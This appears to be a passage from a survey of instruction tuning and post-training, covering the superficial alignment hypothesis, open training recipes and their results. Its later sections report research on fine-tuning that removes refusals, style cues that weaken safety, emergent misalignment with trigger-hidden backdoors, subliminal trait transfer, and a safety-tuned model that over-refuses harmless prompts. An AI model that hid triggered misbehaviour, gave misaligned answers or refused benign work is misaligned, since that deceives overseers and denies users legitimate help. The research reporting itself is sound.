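Whether such results refute the hypothesis depends on what it means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that replaces "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a length in bits. A task T consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score d, given a model with weights θ, is

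C(T_d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ d }

C(T_d | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on the task with access to the model, and C(T_d) is the length of the shortest program that does so without it. The hypothesis is then that C(T_d) is large and C(T_d | θ) is small for many useful tasks. The difference between them measures how much information the model contains about the task.

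The idea extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No procedure can compute either quantity in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote many programs and kept the best score at each length. The length includes a Python script and any data or parameters it loads, but not standard software libraries or the model itself.

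They built the programs in three ways, which correspond to three of the claims about prompting, data and parameters:

- **Prompting.** The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them before each question.
- **Training data.** The program contains a set of examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Stored parameters.** The program contains a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA correction, and adds them to the model. The data and computation used to find those weights do not count.

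The first two kinds of program store their text in compressed form, using the model's own predictions. A token with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.001 takes about ten. The total is the training loss L in different units, summed over tokens instead of averaged. Examples the model predicts well therefore add little to a program's length.

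The experiments covered GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval's checkable instructions, using the base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Unadapted, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably the script, since the prompting script takes 3,704 bits before any examples. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score for translation from 22.6 to 34.4. IFEval took more information, with scores peaking at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. For comparison, Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 24 terabytes of text.

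Generally, the best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training data, and the best long ones used stored parameters. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can therefore be compared by program length, whereas previously there was no common measure for a thousand examples and a thousand parameters.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The best program they found for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems. The pretrained model could reach 67.6%, but needed a program of about 5 million bits. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4%, with a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement for either model. The researchers interpret this to mean that post-training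 makes abilities from pretraining easy to access.

That interpretation has limits. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the fall in program length. Program length also excludes the post-trained weights, although producing them took about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3 and 180 for the Olmo 3 family. A short program for the post-trained model could therefore mean that post-training made information already in the weights easier to use or that it added new information. SmolLM3 also scored 24 points higher after post-training than any program achieved from its pretrained version.

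All the measured lengths are upper limits, so shorter programs may exist. A working 4,358-bit program still proves that 4,358 bits are enough, but a long program is poor evidence that a task needs much information. The researchers also could not estimate C(T_d), the length without a model, so they had to assume that the tasks are complex to begin with.

The definition answers some earlier objections. Training only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gave neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K with Olmo 3 7B, so its failure to match full training does not show that mathematics needs a large change. The rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues found also fit the new version of the hypothesis, since a higher d can require a longer program. But a short program can change more than style, since a few worked solutions take little space and still demonstrate a method. The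 definition therefore supports the claim that adaptation takes little information, but not the claim that it changes only format.

It also leaves open which score d to demand and how short a program must be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose, so they report the whole curve of score against program length. For Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits reached 72.2%, but reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. Their largest programs did not do substantially better than that. The adaptation can therefore be called superficial if d is 70%, but the experiments found no program that reached 90%.

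## Instruction data within the full training of released chat models

In most experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis, researchers fine-tuned a base model once, on a fairly small dataset. Developers who release chat models train them in several post-training stages, and written answers are only part of the data. A few developers publish the data and the model from each stage, so outsiders can see how much each stage adds.

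### Llama 2-Chat and the move to comparisons

Meta began tuning Llama 2 on public instruction data from the FLAN collection. Touvron and colleagues found that much of the public data lacked the variety and quality needed for a conversational assistant, so they set aside millions of examples and paid contractors to write new ones. Results improved notably with far fewer examples, and Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540.

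Meta stopped collecting written answers after researchers compared 180 of them with the tuned model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good. It then moved its annotators to choosing between answers and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written answer it had collected. Touvron and colleagues note the similarity to LIMA's findings, but Meta's decision shows that another kind of data had become more useful, not that the model had nothing more to learn.

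For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, and marked the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The reward model used these ratings through the loss

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores further apart when the annotator saw a clear difference. On comparisons kept out of training, Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators 81% of the time when one answer was significantly better, and 55% of the time when the difference was negligible. A separate reward model scored safety, because the two aims can conflict.

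Meta used the reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth version, it used rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on that answer. This is still instruction tuning, but the model writes the answers, and people's preferences affect only which ones are chosen. Meta then added PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that draws new answers from the model as training updates it.

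Meta trained the third version in this cycle only on the second version's answers. It became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier versions. Meta also sampled answers only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on them. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which several studies compared with its base model to see what alignment changes, was therefore also trained on answers from a model ten times its size.

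Early versions of the model stopped following a standing instruction, such as to answer as Oscar Wilde, after a few turns. The researchers used some of the supervised data to correct this. They added the instruction to every user message in a conversation, had the model reply, and then deleted the instruction from all but the first message. They trained on the edited conversation and computed the loss only on the last reply. The resulting model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. Orca 2 later used a similar method, called prompt erasing.

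With GPT-4 as the judge, the final model beat ChatGPT on more than 60% of prompts. In human evaluations on about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won only 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5%, and lost about as many as it won. Those prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the win rates can't show whether preference training made the model more accurate.

### From Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr to Gemma 3

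Mistral 7B Instruct's only post-training was instruction tuning on public datasets. Zephyr, an open model built on Mistral 7B later in 2023, added DPO. Its preference data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored other models' answers, so the developers needed no annotators of their own. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from older instruction data, including FLAN and Evol-Instruct.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe Zephyr and their own Tülu 2 as simple, cheap recipes that did well on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval but lagged on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval. The imitation models showed the same gap between preference scores and measured ability.

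Larger companies trained their chat models in more stages. For Llama 3, Meta kept the repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning but replaced PPO with DPO. Over successive Gemma releases, Google combined supervised data with distillation from larger models and reinforcement learning. Neither company published the data, so outsiders can't reproduce each stage separately.

### What the open instruction mixes contain

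The Allen Institute for AI has published two recipes in enough detail to do so. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and made several versions of each, including Think, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers. The table shows the number of examples used for instruction tuning.

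| Kind of request | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and precise instructions | 146,852 | 439,108 |
| Mathematics (with science in Olmo 3) | 334,252 | 956,813 |
| Programming | 142,275 | 669,352 |
| Safety and requests to decline | 110,983 | 86,224 |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 97,156 |
| Academic tasks, tables and other | 104,982 | 5,263 |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,253,916 |

Tülu 3's mix includes nearly every earlier kind of instruction data. About 90,000 prompts come from FLAN's academic tasks. Volunteers wrote 7,132 for OpenAssistant, and paid experts wrote another 9,500. The mix also includes 107,276 programming examples from Evol-Instruct and 100,000 real users' conversations from WildChat. Lambert and colleagues left out ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to have their conversations used for training.

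About 285,000 examples, or 30% of the mix, use the Self-Instruct idea. To keep the generating model from repeating itself, the researchers gave it one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem from that person's point of view. GPT-4o wrote the problems and the mathematical solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. GPT-4o also replaced answers from weaker models, so the mix is in large part distilled from other models.

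To choose the proportions, the researchers first built the best mix they could for each skill alone. They then combined these mixes and added or removed datasets where a skill lagged. They also removed training prompts that overlapped with test questions, which took out 11.3% of one mathematics dataset.

When they left out one kind of data and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was mostly confined to the matching skill:

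- Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5.
- Without WildChat, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%.
- Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7.
- Without the persona-based examples, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6.

The IFEval result needs a qualification because the model was trained on the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. The researchers wrote the persona-based instructions to cover those types.

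Average scores kept rising as more data was added, up to the full 939,344 examples, although scores on TruthfulQA fell. The choice of base model mattered even more for mathematics. After training on the same mix, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematics in its pretraining scored 56.4, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 53.7. Removing all the mathematics examples from the mix lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 8 points, less than half the 17.9-point gap between it and Qwen2.5 7B.

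Olmo 3 Think's mix is more specialised, with mathematics, science and programming making up 72% of it. The answers contain long reasoning traces, mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran programs against test cases and automatically checked whether answers followed precise instructions, keeping only the answers that passed. FLAN is not in this mix but appears elsewhere in Olmo 3's training.

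Reasoning traces have also made instruction data much larger. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later model from the same project, gives the size of the instruction tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think as 45.4 billion tokens, counting prompts. That is one instruction token for every 130 pretraining tokens, compared with one for every 10,000 for FLAN and one for every 1.9 million for LIMA. Olmo Hybrid's reasoning examples are about ten times as long, in tokens, as the examples for its version without reasoning.

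### Gains by stage in Tülu 3

After instruction tuning, Lambert and colleagues had the tuned model and other models answer the same prompts, used a model to judge the answers against each other, and trained with DPO on more than 350,000 preference examples. They finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using problems from GSM8K and MATH and instructions like those in IFEval. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. The last column gives scores for Meta's own instruct model, which has the same base. PopQA asks short factual questions, and the average covers twelve tests, some of which the table omits.

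| Test | Instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 20.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
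| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |

DPO raised the average score by about four points. More than two-fifths of that rise came from AlpacaEval 2, as expected from training on a model judge's preferences. But the MATH score also rose by a third, which is hard to explain by those preferences. The PopQA score didn't change, so preference training seems to have improved how the model worked through problems without adding facts.

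Reinforcement learning had a small effect, mostly on the skills it trained. GSM8K scores rose by 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3, while most other scores stayed level or fell slightly.

The pattern changes with model size. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised MATH from 53.7 to 62.3, and reinforcement learning added less than a point. At 405 billion, DPO lowered MATH from 63.4 to 59.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.3. Some of this may be chance. When the researchers repeated the instruction tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a difference of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

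### Gains by stage in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues followed the same order a year later but used far more computing for reinforcement learning. They released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 reinforcement learning steps, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. In the table below, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and IFBench contains precise instructions with less familiar constraints than those in IFEval.

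| Test | Instruction tuning | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
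| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the base model in mathematics. The Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 on MATH, and the instruction-tuned model scored 95.6, although the test conditions differed because the tuned model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The later training stages together added only 0.6 points, but MATH was by then too easy to show much further progress.

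On harder tests, DPO and reinforcement learning both contributed. DPO added 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.5 points. It also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss and nearly doubled the IFBench score. It added another 7.4 points on AIME but erased the AlpacaEval gain and lowered PopQA by 6 points.

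The last two stages therefore had opposite effects on some tests. AlpacaEval judges rated the model highest after DPO, when it was worst at following exact constraints and well below its final level in mathematics. A developer who chose the version with the best AlpacaEval score would have released a weaker model for technical work.

Ettinger and colleagues found that more instruction tuning on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse, but using Qwen3 32B's answers for DPO improved it. They paired each answer with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer.

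The same text can do harm in one stage and good in another because the two stages use different losses. Instruction tuning makes every token of the reference answer more likely, including the parts that are no better than what the student would have written. DPO trains the student on the difference between two answers. Much of what the two Qwen models share, such as layout and favourite phrases, appears in both answers and largely cancels out, while the quality of their reasoning differs. The student can learn from that difference even when neither answer is worth imitating.

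### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Ettinger and colleagues discard any group of attempts at a problem if all of them earn the same reward. With eight attempts per problem, raising the success rate from 1% to 30% increases the share of usable groups from 8% to 94%, so the same amount of computation yields about twelve times as many usable groups.

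Each attempt also takes a lot of computing. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter run used 160 GPUs to generate answers and 64 to train on them. Extending the run from 750 to 2,300 steps took 21 days on those 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. One run of instruction tuning took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The extension alone used about 12% as much GPU time as the main pretraining run. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing as its pretraining.

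Instruction tuning takes little compute and can keep this effort from being wasted by teaching the model to reason at length, to finish, and to put its answer where a program can find it. Preference training can help further. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains starting from the DPO model than directly from the instruction-tuned one.

The choice of problems also depends on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the researchers had the starting model try each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. The roughly 105,000 final prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general conversation. Programs check responses to the first three types, and a language model scores the conversations.

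Instruction data is not necessary to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without it, and Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. But instruction data does more than prepare a model, and the supervised stage still accounts for most of the final performance on many tests. Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after instruction tuning and 78.1 at the end of training. Since LIMA, developers have stopped treating the instruction-tuned model as the finished one, partly because adding examples eventually stops helping while reinforcement learning continues to help. Olmo 3.1 was still improving when its developers ran out of computing time.

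### What developers reported in 2026

Mistral reports that three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and release of Mistral Large 4 added 13 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and cut the model's output tokens by 30%. The refusal rate on harmful requests about cyberattacks rose from 95% to 97%. Mistral saw no sign that the gains were levelling off, but it did not say what problems it trained on or what instruction data it used before the reinforcement learning.

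The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training in less than a page. The approach is similar to Gemma 3's, apart from the new reasoning mode. Google removed duplicates and examples containing personal information, unsafe answers, or statements in which the model misidentified itself. It also added examples that encourage the model to base its answers on the text in the prompt, to express uncertainty, and to decline to answer when it doesn't know. These additions improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores. This result fits the experiments on unknown facts, in which training on "I don't know" did less damage than training on answers the model had not learned.

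Gemma's scores also show why a single test of instruction following is not enough. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 90.4 on IFEval and 32.0 on IFBench, while the largest Gemma 4 scored 98.9 and 76.0. The improvement is much smaller on IFEval, the older test, whose constraints developers have had years to prepare models for. Google gives no scores for the separate stages, so its report doesn't show whether the supervised data, the reinforcement learning or the reasoning mode produced the improvement.

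Other companies disclosed only part of their recipe. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had extra safety post-training because its weights would be public, but did not describe the data. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open releases because Nvidia publishes a good amount of the data, but not all.

### Instruction data before post-training

The instruction data missing from Olmo 3 Think's supervised mix appears earlier, in mid-training. The previous model, OLMo 2, had already ended its pretraining with a specialised mix that, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), greatly improved many benchmark scores. Olmo 3's mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens. About 5 billion come from FLAN, 20 times as many as Google used to tune the original FLAN model in 2021. Another 1.1 billion come from Tülu 3's instruction mix, and about 8.3 billion are reasoning traces. These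 three sources make up about 14% of the mix, and synthetic mathematics makes up another 19%.

Mid-training raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's average on three mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7 before any post-training. The average then fell to about 61 after a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents. An ordinary comparison between this base model and its instruct version would not count the mid-training gain as an effect of post-training, even though some of the gain came from data that developers once used only in post-training.

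To measure how much the instruction data and reasoning traces contributed, Ettinger and colleagues tested one of their trial mixes with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Every group of tests improved when they were included, with the average rising from 43.1 to 48.7 in mathematics, from 23.3 to 24.4 in code, and from 66.7 to 68.1 in question answering. However, the experiment changed the subject matter of the data as well as its format. Reasoning traces contain a lot of worked mathematics, which could explain why mathematics gained most.

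Including such data involves a trade-off. A trial mix with more mathematics, code and reasoning traces and no instruction or question-answering data scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. It scored 65.9 in question answering, compared with 73.1 for the final mix.

Older instruction collections can also leak test questions into the base model. Ettinger and colleagues found entire validation sets from benchmarks in their copy of FLAN. They removed more than 60,000 training examples from one reading test alone. Removing the overlaps lowered some scores substantially and left others unchanged. Such leaks can also mislead research on reinforcement learning. If a base model was trained on the test problems, rewards unrelated to correctness can appear to improve its reasoning as much as rewards based on correctness.

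A base model can learn from the content of millions of instructions in mid-training, but its developers still teach it the conventions of a conversation afterwards. In one test, the researchers left the chat template's special markers in the mid-training data. The base model then inserted the markers into its answers, so the scoring software could no longer read the answers and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. When they kept the template but wrote it in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. They decided to separate messages with blank lines in mid-training and leave the special markers for instruction tuning.

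Outsiders can search Olmo 3's mid-training data for examples that resemble test questions, which they cannot do for Llama 3, Gemma 4 or Qwen2.5. They cannot even compare Qwen3 32B with its base model, because Alibaba did not release the base model.

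## Instruction data and the safety of open-weight models

Developers teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests partly by including refusals in its instruction data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can then train it further on their own data, with or without refusals. Whether the original safety training still works afterward depends largely on what it changed in the model.

### Teaching refusal with a few hundred examples

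Most early instruction datasets taught models to carry out any request, including harmful ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca's data. They read its answers to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 of the answers unsafe.

"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" built its safety data from 2,000 questions in an Anthropic dataset, which hired workers had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the Alpaca data and trained a new model on each mixture. They used LoRA, which trained only about 2.1 million parameters, equal to 0.03% of the model's total.

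A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers. The scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data, reduced them substantially. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and another open model, Falcon 7B, gave similar results. The added examples had almost no effect on ability. With 2,000 of them, the score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 77.2 to 77.1, and the win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 30% to 33%, which is within the margin of error.

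However, the model with 2,000 safety examples became overcautious. The researchers gave it 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo, and it wrongly treated more than half of them as unsafe. This is probably because words such as "kill" appeared mostly in examples that ended in a refusal, so the model could reach a low loss by reacting to the word alone.

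The form of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply when the same kind of request came as an instruction to write a guide. Even the model without safety data usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but would argue for it when told to. The models had evidently learned how to respond to certain kinds of request rather than a principle they applied to all requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to find ways around the refusals.

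### How further training weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started with two models that already had extensive safety training: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Their test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

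Training on a small set of harmful examples removed most of the refusals of Llama 2 chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even for kinds of request that the examples didn't cover. Harmless data did less damage, but far more people use it. Training on Alpaca's data raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly's data also weakened both models' refusals. A developer who turns a chat model into a tutor for school pupils, to use the paper's example, may not realize that the training has weakened its refusals.

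Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Alpaca's data fits both explanations because the assistant carries out almost every request in it. The LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues trained on Alpaca alone is an example of what happens when nothing counteracts such training.

Safety training may also be easy to undo because it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base models and found the largest differences in those tokens. Base models without any safety training gave much safer answers when the researchers started the reply with a standard refusal phrase, because the models continued the refusal.

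Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe this mathematically. Let S be the probability that a model's answer is safe, averaged over prompts. After a small change to the model, S changes by approximately

ΔS = Σₜ Σ_c P(c) Σᵥ q(v|c) Δp(v|c)

Here c is a possible beginning of the reply, up to position t, and P(c) is the probability that the model writes c. Δp(v|c) is the change in the probability that token v comes next, and q(v|c) is the probability that the full reply is safe if v comes next.

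Suppose a model begins its replies to harmful requests with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. If 99% of the "Sorry" replies and 5% of the "Sure" replies are safe, about 94% of all its replies to these requests are safe. If fine-tuning then moves 40 percentage points of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", the share of safe replies falls by 0.4 × (0.99 − 0.05), or about 38 percentage points, even though only the first token's probabilities have changed.

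Huang and colleagues explain the importance of early tokens by P(c), which is larger for short beginnings. But the values of P(c) at any one position add up to 1, so P(c) can't be the whole explanation. A more important reason is probably that the first few words largely determine whether the model will comply. After "Sorry", most changes of wording still lead to a safe reply.

The theory divides the effect of fine-tuning into two forces. The driving force comes from the new data and pushes the model towards safe or unsafe answers, depending on which the data resembles more. The rebound force pushes the model away from its current behaviour. In the simplest version of the theory, it is

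R = −s Σ aᵥ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵥ²

where s is the probability of a safe reply, and aᵥ and bᵥ are the probabilities of each next token among safe and unsafe replies. The sum of squares is 1 if all the replies use the same token and 0.25 if they divide equally among four. Take a model that is safe 95% of the time and has four equally common ways to begin an unsafe reply. R is −0.94 if every refusal begins the same way, but only −0.23 if refusals also have four equally common beginnings. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones, and experiments with more and less varied training data agreed with this prediction.

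A model that has lost its safety training still keeps a trace of it. Huang and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed in experiments, that such a model relearns safe behaviour faster than it first learned it. Their theory holds only for small updates, and it assumes that the effects of training examples on one another stay fairly stable during fine-tuning.

### Style and refusal

Ordinary instruction data can also teach a model to associate a style of request with compliance. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. They removed words that only set the form of the answer, such as "create a list of", and left the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the shortened ones. Mistral's models showed the largest difference, while Llama and Gemma models showed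 little difference or complied less often with the original requests. However, some models may have complied less often with the shortened versions because they are less clearly requests.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests that all asked for the same style of answer, either a list or a poem. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that asked for that style. The increase was smaller when they mixed in requests without the style. Placing the style words at the beginning or the end of the request made little difference.

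Their remedy was to add a small number of safety examples in the same styles as the fine-tuning data. In tests on three models, this preserved refusals better than five other defences, including the method of Bianchi and colleagues. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one kind of writing should therefore include refusals of harmful requests for that kind of writing.

### Emergent misalignment

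Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

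The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the tuned model gave hardly any misaligned answers. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only where the prompt included a particular trigger, and the tuned model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong. The LessWrong critique of LIMA had raised this possibility in theory.

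Researchers have since found emergent misalignment in several model families after training them on bad medical, financial or other risky advice. One explanation is that the model learns a general "bad" character more easily than a fault confined to one subject. Another is that the fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested which properties of the data determine how far the behaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with 4,100 training prompts and bad answers. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned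 only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

Bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model that has learned to tutor badly in medicine is thus more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise medical text badly. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because the model tells the user what to do in both. Open-ended questions revealed more misalignment than narrow ones, which allow few answers that are both harmful and coherent. A safety test made up mostly of summaries could therefore miss the problem.

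The researchers also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences in which each task had two possible answer rules. They called one rule aligned and the other misaligned, then fine-tuned the model on the misaligned rule in one part of the data. The change spread furthest for the tasks the model had learned best, although this result comes from only six tasks.

Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever task had caused it. This agrees with the finding that models relearn safe behaviour quickly, though the style experiments suggest that refusals of harmful requests need more closely matched examples.

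### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could recognise the examples that cause emergent misalignment as bad. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from a teacher model to a student through data that looks harmless. They told a version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, had it write number sequences, and removed any output that wasn't a correctly formatted sequence. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these examples, a student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

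Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher had been through the insecure-code training, students trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The main condition for a trait to transfer is that the teacher and student start from the same base model or very similar ones. A teacher with a new trait then differs from the student by a particular change in the parameters. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject, its parameters move partly in the direction of that change. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. If the student has different initial parameters, the same change doesn't correspond to the trait, and the trait usually doesn't transfer.

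In these experiments, the student learned from text the teacher had written. Askin and colleagues extended them to on-policy distillation and to a form of off-policy distillation in which the student matches the teacher's token probabilities on the teacher's own answers. They misaligned a teacher by training it on one of their 12 datasets, then used harmless prompts to train a student that started from the same original model.

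Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to the student even in on-policy distillation, where none of the training text came from the teacher. The effect was about as strong as in off-policy distillation and stronger than in ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. They also changed the data while keeping the same teacher, for instance by using mathematics problems as prompts. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment mainly affected.

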